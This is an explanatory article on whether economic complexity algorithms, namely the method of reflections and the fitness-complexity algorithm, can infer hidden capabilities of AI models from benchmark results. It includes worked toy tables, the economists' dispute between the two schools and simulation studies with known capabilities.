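# Economic complexity algorithms as a way to infer hidden AI capabilities from test results

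## What are economic complexity methods, and why apply them to AI test results?

Economic complexity methods are algorithms that use a table of countries' exports to estimate what each country can produce. *The Building Blocks of Economic Complexity* (Hidalgo and Hausmann, 2009) introduced the first of them, and economists have since used the resulting scores to explain differences in income and to forecast growth. The World Bank and the European Commission now use such scores in policy documents, according to the encyclopedia entry *Complexity* (Chacua and Hartog, 2026).

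AI researchers have a similar table, with a row for each AI model, a column for each test and a score in each cell. They want to know which abilities produced the scores, but nobody has yet established whether the economists' algorithms can help.

### Inferring what a country can do from what it sells

Hidalgo and Hausmann set out to explain why the income gap between countries has widened even though countries can buy inputs from one another on a global market. In a sample of 60 countries, income per person at the 95th percentile was about 3 times that at the 5th in 1820, and almost 18 times by 2000. They argue that a country cannot import everything it needs. Property rights, regulation, infrastructure and particular labor skills have to exist locally, and countries differ in how many of these "capabilities" they have.

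Nobody has a list of these capabilities. We can guess at some, such as a well-organized education system, but *Complexity of Products* points out that there is no principled way to classify and measure them in advance. Exports still provide evidence of them, because a country that sells a product competitively on the world market must have the capabilities that product requires, even if no economist could list them.

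Hidalgo and Hausmann explain the inference with Lego. Each capability is a piece, each country is a child's bucket of pieces, and each product is a Lego model. A child can build a model only if the bucket holds every piece it needs. Someone who knows which children built which models can therefore work out a good deal about what the buckets contain without looking inside.

The analogy is based on a network with three layers: countries, capabilities and products. Countries connect to the capabilities they have, and products connect to the capabilities they need. A country exports a product if it has every capability the product needs, and no capability can substitute for a missing one. Trade statistics record only which country exports which product, so the capabilities are hidden. The algorithms are attempts to infer something about them.

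The data go into a table of ones and zeros. A country gets a 1 for a product if the product makes up at least as large a share of the country's exports as it does of world trade. Economists call the ratio of these two shares revealed comparative advantage. A country's diversification is the number of products for which it has a 1, and a product's ubiquity is the number of countries that have a 1 for it.

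Neither a country's diversification nor the rarity of its products is enough alone to infer its capabilities. In Hidalgo and Hausmann's data, Malaysia and Pakistan were equally diversified, each exporting 104 products. But on average, 18 countries exported each of Malaysia's products, compared with 27.5 for Pakistan's. The countries that exported Malaysia's products were also more diversified, with 163 products on average, compared with 142 for Pakistan's. Hidalgo and Hausmann conclude that Malaysia had more capabilities. Rarity can also mislead, since a product may be rare because of geology. Chacua and Hartog give the example of oil, which can look complex on a simple count although many of its exporters sell little else.

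The algorithms deal with this by alternately scoring countries by the products they export and products by the countries that export them. The method of reflections, from the 2009 paper, uses averages and leads to a country score called the Economic Complexity Index. The fitness-complexity algorithm, proposed by Tacchella and colleagues in 2012, instead gives more weight to a product's weakest exporters, which lowers its score. In the 2024 figures that Chacua and Hartog report, Japan has the highest Economic Complexity Index and Chad the lowest. Photographic plates and film are the most complex product, and cocoa beans the least.

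### From countries to AI models

When the method is applied to AI test results, AI models replace countries, tasks replace products, and passing scores replace exports. The table becomes a model-by-task matrix, with one row per model and one column per task. The hidden middle layer consists of latent capabilities, which are abilities that researchers have to infer from the pattern of successes and failures because they can't observe them directly. A model's diversification is the number of tasks it passes, and a task's ubiquity is the number of models that pass it.

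An invented example shows what such a matrix can and cannot contain. Suppose there are three latent capabilities: reading, arithmetic and coding. Summarizing a letter takes reading alone, a word problem takes reading and arithmetic, fixing a bug takes reading and coding, and writing a budgeting program takes all three. Model A has every capability, B lacks coding, C lacks arithmetic, and D can only read. An observer sees just this:

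| | Summarize a letter | Solve a word problem | Fix a bug | Write a budgeting program | Diversification |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Model C | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ubiquity | 4 | 2 | 2 | 1 | |

Apart from model C, the models form a nested pattern, in which each weaker model passes only a subset of the tasks that stronger models pass. D passes some of what B passes, and B passes some of what A passes. Sorting a nested table puts its ones in a triangle in one corner. Model C doesn't fit this pattern, because it has the same total as B but each passes a task that the other fails. This mismatch is the only sign in the table that arithmetic and coding are separate abilities. A perfectly nested table is easy to turn into a ranking, but a single scale of ability would explain it completely, so it offers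 no evidence of a second capability.

The term "nestedness" comes from ecology, where species that live in places with few species tend also to live in places with many (Straka, Caldarelli and colleagues, 2017, *From Ecology to Finance (and Back?)*). Trade follows a similar pattern. *Maximum-Entropy Tools for Economic Fitness and Complexity* notes that rich countries export nearly everything, from the most complex products to the simplest commodities. *The complex dynamics of products and its asymptotic properties* explains this pattern through the hidden layer of capabilities. Almost every country has some of them, but only developed countries have the rarer ones.

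Alternatively, the triangle may show only that some rows are fuller than others and some columns are easier to fill. Straka and colleagues cite an analysis of 60 real networks in which the row and column totals were enough to explain the nestedness in almost 90% of cases. The triangle is also imperfect for language models. On two sets of mathematics problems, *JE-IRT* (2025) found that models with lower overall accuracy correctly answered some questions that more accurate models missed.

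The columns of a model-by-task matrix can be of two kinds. In some tables, each column is a single question or task. *EIP* (Zhang, Hu and colleagues, 2026) used 30 models and 35,550 questions. Stanford AIMS's *AlgoTune* table covers 18 models and 154 programming tasks, which involve making numerical programs run faster. The table converts graded results to pass or fail by recording a speedup of 1.0 or more as 1 and anything lower as 0, so a hundredfold improvement and a marginal one get the same score.

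In other tables, each column is a whole benchmark, meaning a fixed set of questions with a scoring rule, and each cell holds an overall score. *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, from Epoch AI, a research organization that tracks AI progress, combines around 40 benchmarks to estimate the capabilities of around 200 models. It reduces each model to one number, which Epoch AI itself calls over-simplified. A benchmark score averages out lucky guesses, which a single question cannot do. But it also combines questions that may require quite different capabilities, so the table no longer shows which of them a model could answer.

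Tables of whole benchmarks also have many empty cells. *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, which extends Epoch AI's single scale of model capability to four skills, had results for only 6% of the cells. An empty cell in a benchmark table usually means that nobody ran the test, whereas in trade data it usually means that the country does not export the product. An algorithm that treated empty benchmark cells as failures would penalize models for tests they never took.

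### What the transfer might offer

The main attraction of these methods is that a benchmark's name is a poor guide to what it tests. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, observes that researchers often equate a good score on a mathematics benchmark with mathematical ability. But a model may have seen the questions during training, the answer key may contain mistakes, and changing the names in an arithmetic problem can shift the score. Construct validity is the degree to which a test measures what it is meant to measure.

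Task descriptions have the same weakness. In *Self-building benchmarks*, del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler (2025) gave language models practical exams on tasks from a US government database of occupations. The average score was 85.6% on "prepare and manage distance learning program budgets" but 30.3% on the same task for biomass plants. Language models wrote the exams, and each average covers only a few, so some of the gap may come from the exams rather than the work. Even so, readers would learn very little about what the models could do if both results were labelled "budgeting".

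One remedy is to draw up a better list of abilities. The ADeLe project, described in *Tracking AI progress across 18 cognitive dimensions*, picks 18 dimensions from the literature on psychological testing and then works out how much various benchmarks require each one. The central idea of economic complexity methods, by contrast, is that one can estimate the combined presence of capabilities "without having to define them" (Hidalgo and Stojkoski, 2025, *The Theory of Economic Complexity*). This matters if a model acquires an ability that nobody thought to list. If the same few models started to pass the same few tasks, the pattern would appear in the matrix even if those tasks had no label in common.

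These algorithms return numbers without naming the abilities they might represent, so a person has to look at the tasks and guess what they share. The common cause might be something other than an ability. When Kearns applied a standard statistical model of hidden abilities to benchmark results, the dominant factor appeared to be a proxy for model size.

Economists have also applied these methods outside trade. Chacua and Hartog list applications to scientific publications, patents, regional employment and open-source software, and *Mapping job fitness and skill coherence into wages* mentions earlier uses of the fitness-complexity algorithm on species in ecosystems and on chess players. Chacua and Hartog also warn that some assumptions built into the original measures may not suit other settings. Revealed comparative advantage is a likely example, because it describes what a country exports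 relative to the rest of its own exports, whereas whether a model passes a test doesn't depend on how well it does on other tests.

### Three separate claims

Someone who proposes the transfer could be claiming any of three things, and evidence for one of them does little for the others.

The most modest claim is that the algorithms rank AI models better than a plain average of their scores does. A ranking requires only one number per model, which the Economic Complexity Index and fitness each provide.

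A bolder claim is that the matrix can show several distinct capabilities and which models have them, something a single ranking cannot do. In the invented example above, a ranking must either tie B and C or place one above the other, and neither result shows that one can do arithmetic and the other can code. Hidalgo and Stojkoski likewise argue that a single index may rank economies usefully but cannot reproduce the clusters that appear when one maps which products countries tend to export together. For that, economists use relatedness, which estimates how close a country is to a product it does not yet export, based on which products tend to be exported together.

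The third claim is that today's matrix indicates what a model, or its successor, will be able to do next. Trade data offer some support for this approach. Hidalgo and Hausmann looked at products that a country barely exported in 1992 but exported significantly by 2000. They found that the country's earlier position in the network predicted how ubiquitous these new exports were and how diversified their existing exporters were. This predicts the kind of product a country will add, but not which product. To warn about a dangerous AI capability, one mostly needs to know which capability it will be.

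### What researchers have tried so far

As of December 2026, no published study appears to have applied the method of reflections or the fitness-complexity algorithm, by name, to AI test results. Searches of preprint archives, the medical database PubMed and the wider web found none, but they could easily have missed an unpublished attempt or one under another name.

Despite its title, *Mapping AI Economic Complexity* (Moon, Hwang and colleagues, 2026) studies countries rather than AI models. It measures which countries export 103 kinds of goods that AI depends on. The Complexity Science Hub's *Seeing Global Trade Through the Lens of Physics* (2026) lists "agentic AI" (AI systems that carry out tasks on their own) among the areas that might benefit from these tools, but does not test this.

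Del Rio-Chanona and Einsiedler come closer, saying explicitly that researchers should infer language models' capabilities from test performance, as economists infer countries' capabilities from exports. Their 13 models and 149 candidate tasks could have formed a suitable matrix, but their main analysis reports average scores and uses neither algorithm.

The most similar method is an algorithm by Zhang and colleagues that passes scores back and forth between models and questions. It was inspired by PageRank, the algorithm for ranking web pages, rather than by economics. The other related methods, item response theory and factor analysis, come from psychological testing, and researchers have already applied both to language models. Item response theory models the chance of success from a test-taker's ability and a question's properties. Factor analysis explains the correlations among many scores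 by a few hidden variables.

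## How do the method of reflections and the fitness-complexity algorithm work?

Both algorithms score models by the tasks they pass and tasks by the models that pass them. Because each set of scores depends on the other, each algorithm starts with a rough guess and updates both sets until they settle.

An invented table of four models and five tasks is small enough to check by hand:

| | t1 | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | Diversification |
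|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 4 |
| Model B | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 3 |
| Model C | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| Model D | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Ubiquity | 4 | 3 | 2 | 1 | 1 | |

B and C each pass three tasks. B's third is t3, which A also passes, and C's is t5, which no other model passes. C ranks second by fitness but last by the Economic Complexity Index, below a model that passes only one task.

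### The method of reflections

Hidalgo and Hausmann begin with the totals in the margins of the table. Let d(i) be the diversification of model i, and u(t) the ubiquity of task t. These totals are the scores in round 0. In every later round N, the new scores are:

k(i, N) = (1 / d(i)) × Σ k(t, N−1), summed over the tasks t that model i passes

k(t, N) = (1 / u(t)) × Σ k(i, N−1), summed over the models i that pass task t

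In round 1, a model's score is the average ubiquity of its tasks: 2.5 for A, 3 for B, 2.67 for C and 4 for D. A low number means that the model passes rare tasks. A task's score is the average diversification of the models that pass it, which gives 2.75, 3.33, 3.5, 4 and 3 for t1 to t5. In round 2, A's score is the average of the first four of those numbers, or 3.40. For models, even rounds therefore give refined versions of diversification, and odd rounds give refined versions of ubiquity. The even rounds go as follows:

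| | Round 0 | Round 2 | Round 4 | Round 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 4 | 3.40 | 3.25 | 3.20 |
| Model B | 3 | 3.19 | 3.20 | 3.19 |
| Model C | 3 | 3.03 | 3.11 | 3.15 |
| Model D | 1 | 2.75 | 3.09 | 3.16 |

All four scores are closing in on the same number, 3.18, and by round 6 C has slipped below D. To see why, it helps to combine the two equations. As Mealy, Farmer and Teytelboym (2017), in *Interpreting Economic Complexity*, explain, two rounds of averaging amount to multiplying the row scores by a square matrix, here called W, with one row and one column per model:

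W(i, j) = (1 / d(i)) × Σ 1/u(t), summed over the tasks t that models i and j both pass

Each entry W(i, j) is also the probability of ending up at model j after starting at model i, picking at random one of the tasks it passes, and then picking at random one of the models that pass that task. D passes only t1, so the chance of going from D to each of the four models is 1/4. From C, the chance of picking t5, which only C passes, is 1/3, and the total chance of returning to C is 19/36, or 53%.

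Since these probabilities add up to 1 in each row, every new score is a weighted average of the old ones. An eigenvector of W is a set of scores that multiplication by W changes only by a common factor, called the eigenvalue. If all models have the same score, averaging leaves it unchanged, so a set of identical scores is always an eigenvector, with eigenvalue 1. This is the first eigenvector, and it doesn't distinguish between models.

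Averaging shrinks all other patterns of scores. The second eigenvector is the pattern that shrinks most slowly, in this example by a factor of 0.377 every two rounds. After many rounds the scores are almost equal, but the tiny differences that remain follow the second eigenvector. Hidalgo and Hausmann ran 18 rounds for one of their growth forecasts. Economists now usually compute the eigenvector directly, then subtract its mean and divide by its standard deviation to get the Economic Complexity Index. A review of the field, *Economic complexity and the sustainability transition* (2023), points out that the method of reflections gives the same values only after this standardization.

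The second eigenvector's overall size and sign are arbitrary, so the example fixes both by setting A's entry to 1. The other entries are then about 0.45 for B, −1.65 for C and −0.40 for D. A's entry can be checked by multiplying the first row of W by this vector. The result, (25 × 1 + 13 × 0.45 − 7 × 1.65 − 3 × 0.40) / 48, is about 0.377, which is the eigenvalue times 1.

### Why the index puts C last

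The Economic Complexity Index is not a refined count of the tasks a model passes. This follows from a property that Mealy and colleagues stress: before standardization, multiplying each row's index by its diversification and adding up the results always gives zero. Here, 4 × 1 + 3 × 0.45 − 3 × 1.65 − 1 × 0.40 = 0. The index and diversification can still be correlated, and in this example their correlation is about 0.38.

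Mealy and colleagues show that the second eigenvector approximately solves a clustering problem. The problem is to divide the models into two groups so that models in the same group pass similar tasks. The similarity of two models is the sum of 1/u(t) over the tasks both pass, so a shared rare task counts for more than a shared common one. A good division leaves little similarity between the groups without making either group very small. The best division minimizes the "normalized cut", which is the total similarity between the groups multiplied by the sum of 1/size for the two groups, where a group's size is the total diversification of its members. Finding this division exactly is computationally infeasible for large tables, but the second eigenvector gives an approximate answer. Models with positive values go into one group and models with negative values into the other.

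This puts A and B in one group and C and D in the other. Checking all seven possible divisions of the four models shows that leaving C on its own is very slightly better, with a normalized cut of 0.649 against 0.655. So the main division in this table is between C and the models that resemble A, and D doesn't clearly belong to either side. D passes only the task that every model passes, so its score comes from a plain average of all four models and lands near the middle. C is last because it is the least like A, and its position doesn't show whether it is weak.

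The tasks divide the same way. Averaging the scores of the models that pass each task puts t4 at 1 and t5 at −1.65, the two ends of the scale, although exactly one model passes each. *Reinterpreting Economic Complexity* (2024) describes the procedure as clustering rows and columns together.

In trade data, the main division separates rich countries from poor ones because, as Mealy and colleagues find, they specialize in different kinds of products. Countries with high scores have similar exports, but those with low scores export more varied things, so the countries do not form two tidy groups. The algebra does not guarantee that the main division runs from weak to strong. In a table of AI models, it could separate models trained for coding from models trained for conversation, and the index would then rank one specialty above the other.

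### The fitness-complexity algorithm

The fitness-complexity algorithm gives each model a fitness F and each task a complexity Q, all of which start at 1. In each round, it computes new values from the previous round's values:

F(i) = Σ Q(t), summed over the tasks t that model i passes

Q(t) = 1 / Σ (1 / F(i)), summed over the models i that pass task t

It then divides every fitness by the average fitness and every complexity by the average complexity, so that both averages are 1. Without this step, the scores could grow or shrink without limit.

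The first equation is a sum, so passing an additional task can never lower a model's fitness directly. The second equation makes the algorithm nonlinear. *Economic Complexity* (Pietronero, Cristelli and colleagues, 2017) explains the reasoning with the example of Germany, which exports almost everything. We therefore learn little about how difficult a product is to make from seeing that Germany exports it. If a country with few capabilities exports it too, the product must be fairly easy to make.

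Because the algorithm sums 1/F, the inverse of fitness, over the models that pass a task, a pass by a weak model lowers the task's complexity much more than a pass by a strong one. Suppose ten models with a fitness of 2 pass a task. Its complexity before normalization is 1 / (10 × 0.5) = 0.2. If a model with a fitness of 0.1 also passes, the sum in the denominator rises from 5 to 15 and the complexity falls to 0.067. If the eleventh model had a fitness of 2 instead, the complexity would fall only to 0.18.

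The scores in the example develop as follows:

| | Start | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Limit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 1 | 1.45 | 1.67 | 1.86 | 2.42 |
| Model B | 1 | 1.09 | 0.87 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Model C | 1 | 1.09 | 1.27 | 1.17 | 0.97 |
| Model D | 1 | 0.36 | 0.20 | 0.13 | 0 |

After round 1, fitness is diversification divided by its average, so B and C still tie. They separate in round 2, when the rarer tasks have gained complexity. In the limit, the complexities are 0 for t1, 0.38 for t2, 0.58 for t3, 2.88 for t4 and 1.15 for t5. C ends with higher fitness than B because t5's complexity is about twice t3's. The Rasch model, the simplest item response model, would leave B and C tied because it uses only total scores.

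Only A passes t4 and only C passes t5, but t4 has two and a half times the complexity of t5. When only one model passes a task, the task's complexity is proportional to that model's fitness, so t4 scores higher only because A is stronger than C. It may be sensible to assume that the task passed by the stronger model is harder, but the table contains no direct comparison of the two tasks.

The harmonic penalty also makes the scores sensitive to lucky guesses. Suppose D guesses the answer to t4 correctly, which changes one cell from 0 to 1. The complexity of t4 then falls from 2.88 to 0.38. A's fitness drops from 2.42 to 0.92, while C's rises from 0.97 to 2.02, so C overtakes A for first place although it passes one task fewer. The second eigenvector does no better, since the same guess makes it rank D first.

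*The mathematics of non-linear metrics for nested networks* (Wu, Shi and colleagues, 2016) tests a variant that sets a product's complexity equal to the fitness of its weakest exporter. This variant sorts trade data into a neater triangle than the original algorithm does, but errors in the data distort its results more. That sensitivity would be a serious problem on a multiple-choice test, where weak models regularly get hard questions right by chance.

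### Why some scores fall to zero

D passes a task, so a fitness of exactly zero looks odd. The clearest explanation comes from the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithm, an older procedure that takes a table of non-negative numbers and looks for a multiplier for each row and each column so that the rows and columns add up to chosen totals. *Equivalence between the Fitness-Complexity and the Sinkhorn-Knopp algorithms* (Mazzilli, Mariani and colleagues, 2022) shows that fitness-complexity solves this problem, with 1/F as the row multipliers and Q as the column multipliers. On export data, the two procedures gave identical rankings, and their scores had a correlation of 1 to within about eight decimal places.

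In the example, setting aside D and t1 for a moment, we can replace each 1 in the table by Q(t)/F(i) and rescale so that each column adds up to 1:

| | t2 | t3 | t4 | t5 | Row total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0.13 | 0.20 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Model B | 0.53 | 0.80 | 0 | 0 | 1.33 |
| Model C | 0.33 | 0 | 0 | 1.00 | 1.33 |
| Column total | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | |

The four columns add up to 4, split equally among the three models, so each row adds up to 4/3. With D and t1 back in the table, there are five columns and four rows, so each row would have to add up to 1.25. But D's only non-zero cell is in column t1, which must add up to 1, so no multipliers can bring D's row to 1.25. The algorithm keeps lowering D's fitness, which raises D's share of t1 towards 1 and lowers the other models' shares towards 0. In the long run, D loses about a quarter of its fitness every two rounds, and both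 its fitness and the complexity of t1 fall towards zero.

The same accounting works for larger tables. Suppose ten strong and ten weak models all pass 30 easy tasks, and only the strong ones pass another 20 hard tasks. There are 50 columns for 20 rows, so each row needs 2.5. The weak models need 25 columns between them and have 30, so their fitness stays positive, at 0.33 against 1.67 for the strong models. With 40 hard tasks, each row needs 3.5. The weak models would then need 35 columns but still have only 30, so their fitness falls to zero, even though the only change is that the test has more tasks they can't pass.

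Pugliese, Zaccaria and Pietronero (2018), in *On the convergence of the Fitness-Complexity Algorithm*, reached this result geometrically. They proved it for tables made of rectangular blocks like the one above and tested a more general rule numerically. The rule applies to a table with rows sorted by fitness and columns sorted by complexity. If a diagonal from the weakest row and easiest column to the strongest row and hardest column crosses the empty corner, where weak rows meet hard columns, some scores will fall to zero. In the four-model example, the diagonal crosses the cell for D's failure on t2.

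The scores fall at different speeds. In a small example from Pugliese and colleagues, one country kept a positive fitness while the other three declined in proportion to 1/n, 1/n² and 1/n³, where n is the number of rounds. After enough rounds, the order of the countries stops changing, even though several scores are approaching zero. The ranking can therefore remain stable, but the gaps between scores depend on the number of rounds. Pugliese and colleagues also suggest that removing the countries whose scores approach zero, along with the products they export, leaves the scores for the rest of the table unchanged.

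For perfectly nested tables, Wu and colleagues derived exact ratios between scores. Their formulas are simplest for the variant in which only the weakest exporter matters. In that variant, if the weakest country exports 10 products and the next one exports those plus 4 more, the ratio of the weakest country's fitness to the next one's is 1 − 4/10 = 0.6. If the second country adds 10 or more, the ratio is zero, so a large jump in diversification is enough to reduce the lowest scores to zero.

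Pugliese and colleagues show that the algorithm has no direct information for comparing two groups of rows that have no columns in common. If the shapes of the blocks don't favor either group, each group's fitness stays at its starting value. Something similar could happen with AI models if two laboratories tested their own models on separate sets of tasks.

### Stabilized versions and cost functions

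*A New and Stable Estimation Method of Country Economic Fitness* (Servedio, Buttà and colleagues, 2018) remedies the collapse by adding a small constant to each equation, which guarantees that the scores converge. After rescaling the results, the method lets the constants shrink to zero, so users don't have to choose a value for them. The results almost match those of the original algorithm.

*Cost Functions in Economic Complexity* (Bellina, Buttà and Servedio, 2025) shows that each of the two algorithms searches for the scores that minimize a certain quantity, which the paper compares to energy in a physical system.

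The Economic Complexity Index works like a set of springs connecting every pair of models, with stiffer springs between models that pass more similar tasks. The energy of the springs is the sum of S(i, j) × (y(i) − y(j))² over all pairs, where S is the similarity and y the score. The first eigenvector has the lowest energy, but it is useless because it gives every model the same score. The index therefore uses the second eigenvector, which has the lowest energy when the scores, weighted by diversification, must add up to zero. Because the springs pull the scores of similar models together, the index is good at showing which models are alike.

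Fitness-complexity involves repulsion instead. Let V stand for a model's fitness, or for 1 divided by a task's complexity. With a small constant δ added, both equations take the same form:

V = δ + Σ 1/V, summed over the neighbors in the network

A model's neighbors are the tasks it passes, and a task's neighbors are the models that pass it. A low V at one end of a link raises the V at the other end. In the energy function, each pass contributes Q(t)/F(i), which is large when a weak model passes a complex task. Mazzilli and colleagues had earlier described this ratio as the energy a country needs to make a product. The algorithm sorts a nested table so well because combinations of low fitness and high complexity would require too much energy to occur.

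Fitness-complexity isn't the best possible sorter, however. Mariani, Mazzilli and colleagues (2023), in *Ranking species in complex ecosystems through nestedness maximization*, defined a penalty for links between low-ranking rows and low-ranking columns, and designed an algorithm to minimize it. Their algorithm achieved a lower penalty than fitness-complexity on all 47 ecological networks they tested.

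The main theoretical result in *Cost Functions in Economic Complexity* is that the fitness energy has a single minimum, so there is only one solution. This is because the energy function curves upward in every direction when the scores are expressed as logarithms. The Complexity Science Hub compares this to a ball rolling in a bowl.

The proof requires δ to be greater than zero, but the original algorithm has δ = 0. In a network with one model and one task, the scores can swing between two values forever when δ = 0, but they settle at about 1.05 from any positive starting point when δ = 0.1.

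Even when there is only one solution, the usual updates aren't guaranteed to reach it. Bellina and colleagues prove that they do when every node has the same number of links. For other networks, they prove it only for starting points close to the solution. In their simulations on a standard test network of karate club members, the updates always reached the same point, which suggests that the result may hold more widely. They also propose an update that moves directly downhill on the energy function, which avoids the swings and needs far fewer steps.

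The proof shows that the same table cannot produce two conflicting answers, but the answer it produces can still be wrong about what a country or a model can do. Servedio therefore went beyond the proof in telling the Complexity Science Hub that policymakers "can now be sure these tools will not deliver unrealistic results".

The original algorithm does not fix the scale of its scores. Mazzilli and colleagues note that multiplying every fitness and every complexity by the same number leaves the ratios of complexity to fitness unchanged. Setting the average to 1 is a convention, and it affects comparisons over time. On trade data, it makes the fitness of rich Western countries appear to decline over four decades. When Mazzilli and colleagues added an imaginary country that exports every product and held its fitness constant, the Western countries' scores stayed roughly level while many Asian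 countries caught up. Someone comparing AI models from different years would face the same choice of scale, and could add an imaginary model that passes every task and hold its fitness constant.

### The dispute between the two schools

The method of reflections comes from César Hidalgo and his collaborators, and the fitness-complexity algorithm comes from a rival group of physicists in Rome that includes Luciano Pietronero.

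The Rome group's argument starts from the nested shape of trade data, which *Measuring the Intangibles* (Cristelli, Gabrielli and colleagues, 2013) contrasts with the specialization that standard economic theory predicts. Pietronero and colleagues therefore think it is a mistake to ignore how many products a country exports. They imagine one country that exports ten products, with complexities from 1 to 10, and another that exports only one, with complexity 6. Averaging gives the first country 5.5 and the second 6, even though the first exports everything the second does.

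Pietronero and colleagues also object that averaging over exporters makes crude oil look complex just because the United States, Britain and Norway export it. They blame the two flaws together for a ranking that put Qatar 31st and China 42nd in 2015. The fitness algorithm put China first and Qatar 118th.

The work of Mealy and colleagues offers a partial answer. If the index measures what kind of things a country exports, a country with many products can score below one with few. They also calculated the index for UK local authorities and US states, using employment in different industries and occupations. It was strongly correlated with earnings or output per person, while diversification was not very informative. These results support the index well as a description of specialization, but they are weaker support for the claim that it measures how many capabilities a country has. Hidalgo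 and Stojkoski have since defended that claim with a theoretical model in which the index always rises with an economy's stock of capabilities.

The dispute intensified in 2017, when Saleh Albeaik, Hidalgo and two colleagues proposed an index called ECI+ in *Improving the Economic Complexity Index*. They reported that it predicted economic growth better than either the original index or fitness. In one of their statistical models, the coefficient was about 0.06 for ECI+ and almost zero for fitness.

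Within weeks, *Why we like the ECI+ algorithm* (Gabrielli, Cristelli and colleagues, 2017) showed that ECI+ was the fitness algorithm. Substituting the equation for complexity into the equation for fitness, and replacing the ones and zeros with exports in dollars, gives the ECI+ formula, apart from the normalization and a correction for country size.

The same algorithm had done well under one name and badly under the other, partly because the input data differed. But the fitness rankings in the ECI+ paper were also strange, with Greece above Japan, Sweden and China. Gabrielli and colleagues could reproduce rankings like these only by running the algorithm for a single round from unusual starting values. After 200 rounds, the results looked like the ones they had published in 2013, which had China 2nd, Japan 4th, Sweden 14th and Greece 34th. This reconstruction is strong evidence that the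 original comparison was faulty, but it does not prove what went wrong.

In the addendum *729 new measures of economic complexity*, Albeaik, Kaltenberg and colleagues (2017) acknowledged that they had overlooked the equivalence, then argued that the choice of algorithm hardly matters. They wrote a general formula with six exponents, which determine whether each step averages, adds or inverts the scores. Some combinations of exponents give the 2009 index and others give fitness. Letting each exponent be −1, 0 or 1 produces 729 variants. In regressions of ten-year economic growth, 29% of the variants had at least 90% of the predictive power of the best one. Albeaik and colleagues concluded that searching for a better variant was a "misguided dead-end question".

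The regressions support this less well than it seems, because they also included each country's income and population. According to the paper, most of the predictive power in one of the periods shown came from income, so almost any variant would have appeared to work. On a stricter count, 32 variants significantly predicted growth in 9 of 15 periods, including the older 2009 index but not fitness. However, the paper standardized all the variants in the same way, whereas Gabrielli and colleagues say that one should first take the logarithm of fitness.

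Pietronero and colleagues rejected this test, arguing that it must be the wrong one if it cannot distinguish between algorithms that rank China and Qatar so differently. A hundred theories of gravity might all predict that a dropped stone will fall without being equally good. Their objection has merit, and it applies more strongly to AI models, which have no obvious counterpart to economic growth. Two algorithms that predict growth equally well could still disagree about which AI model is second and which is last, as they do in the four-model table.

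Pietronero and colleagues' favorite example, that China obviously belongs above Qatar, also has a weakness, because it assumes that one already knows roughly what the right ranking looks like. They do not claim that fitness is perfect, and describe the picture it gives as "impressionistic", accurate overall but not in small details. *On Economic Complexity and the Fitness of Nations* (Morrison, Buldyrev and colleagues, 2017) was more critical of the fitness-complexity algorithm, and concluded that researchers still needed to find stable and reliable measures of fitness and complexity.

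## When do these algorithms recover hidden capabilities?

Trade data cannot show whether the algorithms infer capabilities correctly, because nobody knows what capabilities a country has. Researchers can instead invent economies with known capabilities, calculate what those economies would produce, and compare the algorithms' scores with the known capabilities. They can also apply the algorithms to people whose skill has been measured independently, such as rated chess players.

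### A production model with known capabilities

Hidalgo and Stojkoski invented the economies. In their model, each economy has a probability r of possessing a capability, and each activity, such as making a product, has a probability q of requiring it. Production fails only if the activity requires the capability and the economy lacks it, which has probability q(1 − r). Output is therefore proportional to 1 − q(1 − r). With several capabilities, these terms multiply:

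output = A × Π [1 − q(b) × (1 − r(b))], multiplied over all capabilities b

Here A is a constant that sets the scale. Because the terms multiply, a weakness in one capability lowers the benefit of all the others, and several small weaknesses can together cause a large loss. Suppose an activity requires each of ten capabilities with probability 0.5. An economy that has each capability with probability 0.9 produces 0.95^10, or about 60%, of the maximum output. An economy that has each with probability 0.5 produces only 5.6%.

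This is a softer version of Hidalgo and Hausmann's Lego analogy, in which a child either has a piece or doesn't. Earlier theoretical work usually derived a table of ones and zeros directly from capabilities. Hidalgo and Stojkoski calculate output first, then convert it to ones and zeros using revealed comparative advantage, as economists do with actual exports.

The model with a single capability has an exact solution. An economy gets a 1 for an activity if (r − average r) × (q − average q) is at least zero. Economies with above-average r therefore get ones for the more demanding activities, those with above-average q, and economies with below-average r get ones for the less demanding activities. For example, with four economies and six activities, half of each above average, the two stronger economies have ones only for the three more demanding activities, and the two weaker economies have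 ones only for the other three. The Economic Complexity Index is 1 for both strong economies and −1 for both weak ones.

With one capability, the index shows only whether an economy is above or below the average. An economy just above the average gets the same score as the best one. This fits the finding of Mealy and colleagues that the index approximately divides the rows into two groups, since here the index distinguishes only two groups.

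A fifth economy exactly at the average would get a 1 for every activity, making it the most diversified. Its index would be 0, which correctly places it halfway between the two groups. Hidalgo and Stojkoski conclude that the index isn't "fooled by diversity".

### Ten capabilities

For larger cases, Hidalgo and Stojkoski ran simulations with 100 economies, 1,000 activities and 10 capabilities. In the simplest version, each economy has the same r for all ten capabilities, and the economies' values are evenly spaced from 0 to 1. The index rises smoothly with r and ranks the economies perfectly. Diversification ranks them imperfectly because it peaks at an r of about 0.8, above which economies specialize in the most demanding activities and lose their comparative advantage in some easier ones. The index also ranked economies perfectly in versions with 2 to 60 capabilities, although diversification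 did almost as well when there were 60.

This is an easy test, because a single number describes everything an economy can do. Hidalgo and Stojkoski then let economies be good at some capabilities and bad at others:

r(c, b) = α × r(c) + (1 − α) × a random number between 0 and 1

The first term is economy c's general level, and α is the structured share. If α is 1, an economy is equally strong in everything. If α is 0, its strength in one capability is unrelated to its strength in another. They mixed randomness into the activities' requirements in the same way. They then compared the index with each economy's average across the ten capabilities, and with the leading singular vector, the single pattern that accounts for the most variation in the economies' capabilities.

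The index tracked both closely at a structured share of 0.75, and still did at 0.4, when more than half of every capability level was random. Hidalgo and Stojkoski then repeated the simulation 250 times across 50 values of α and found that the relationship broke down at about 0.35.

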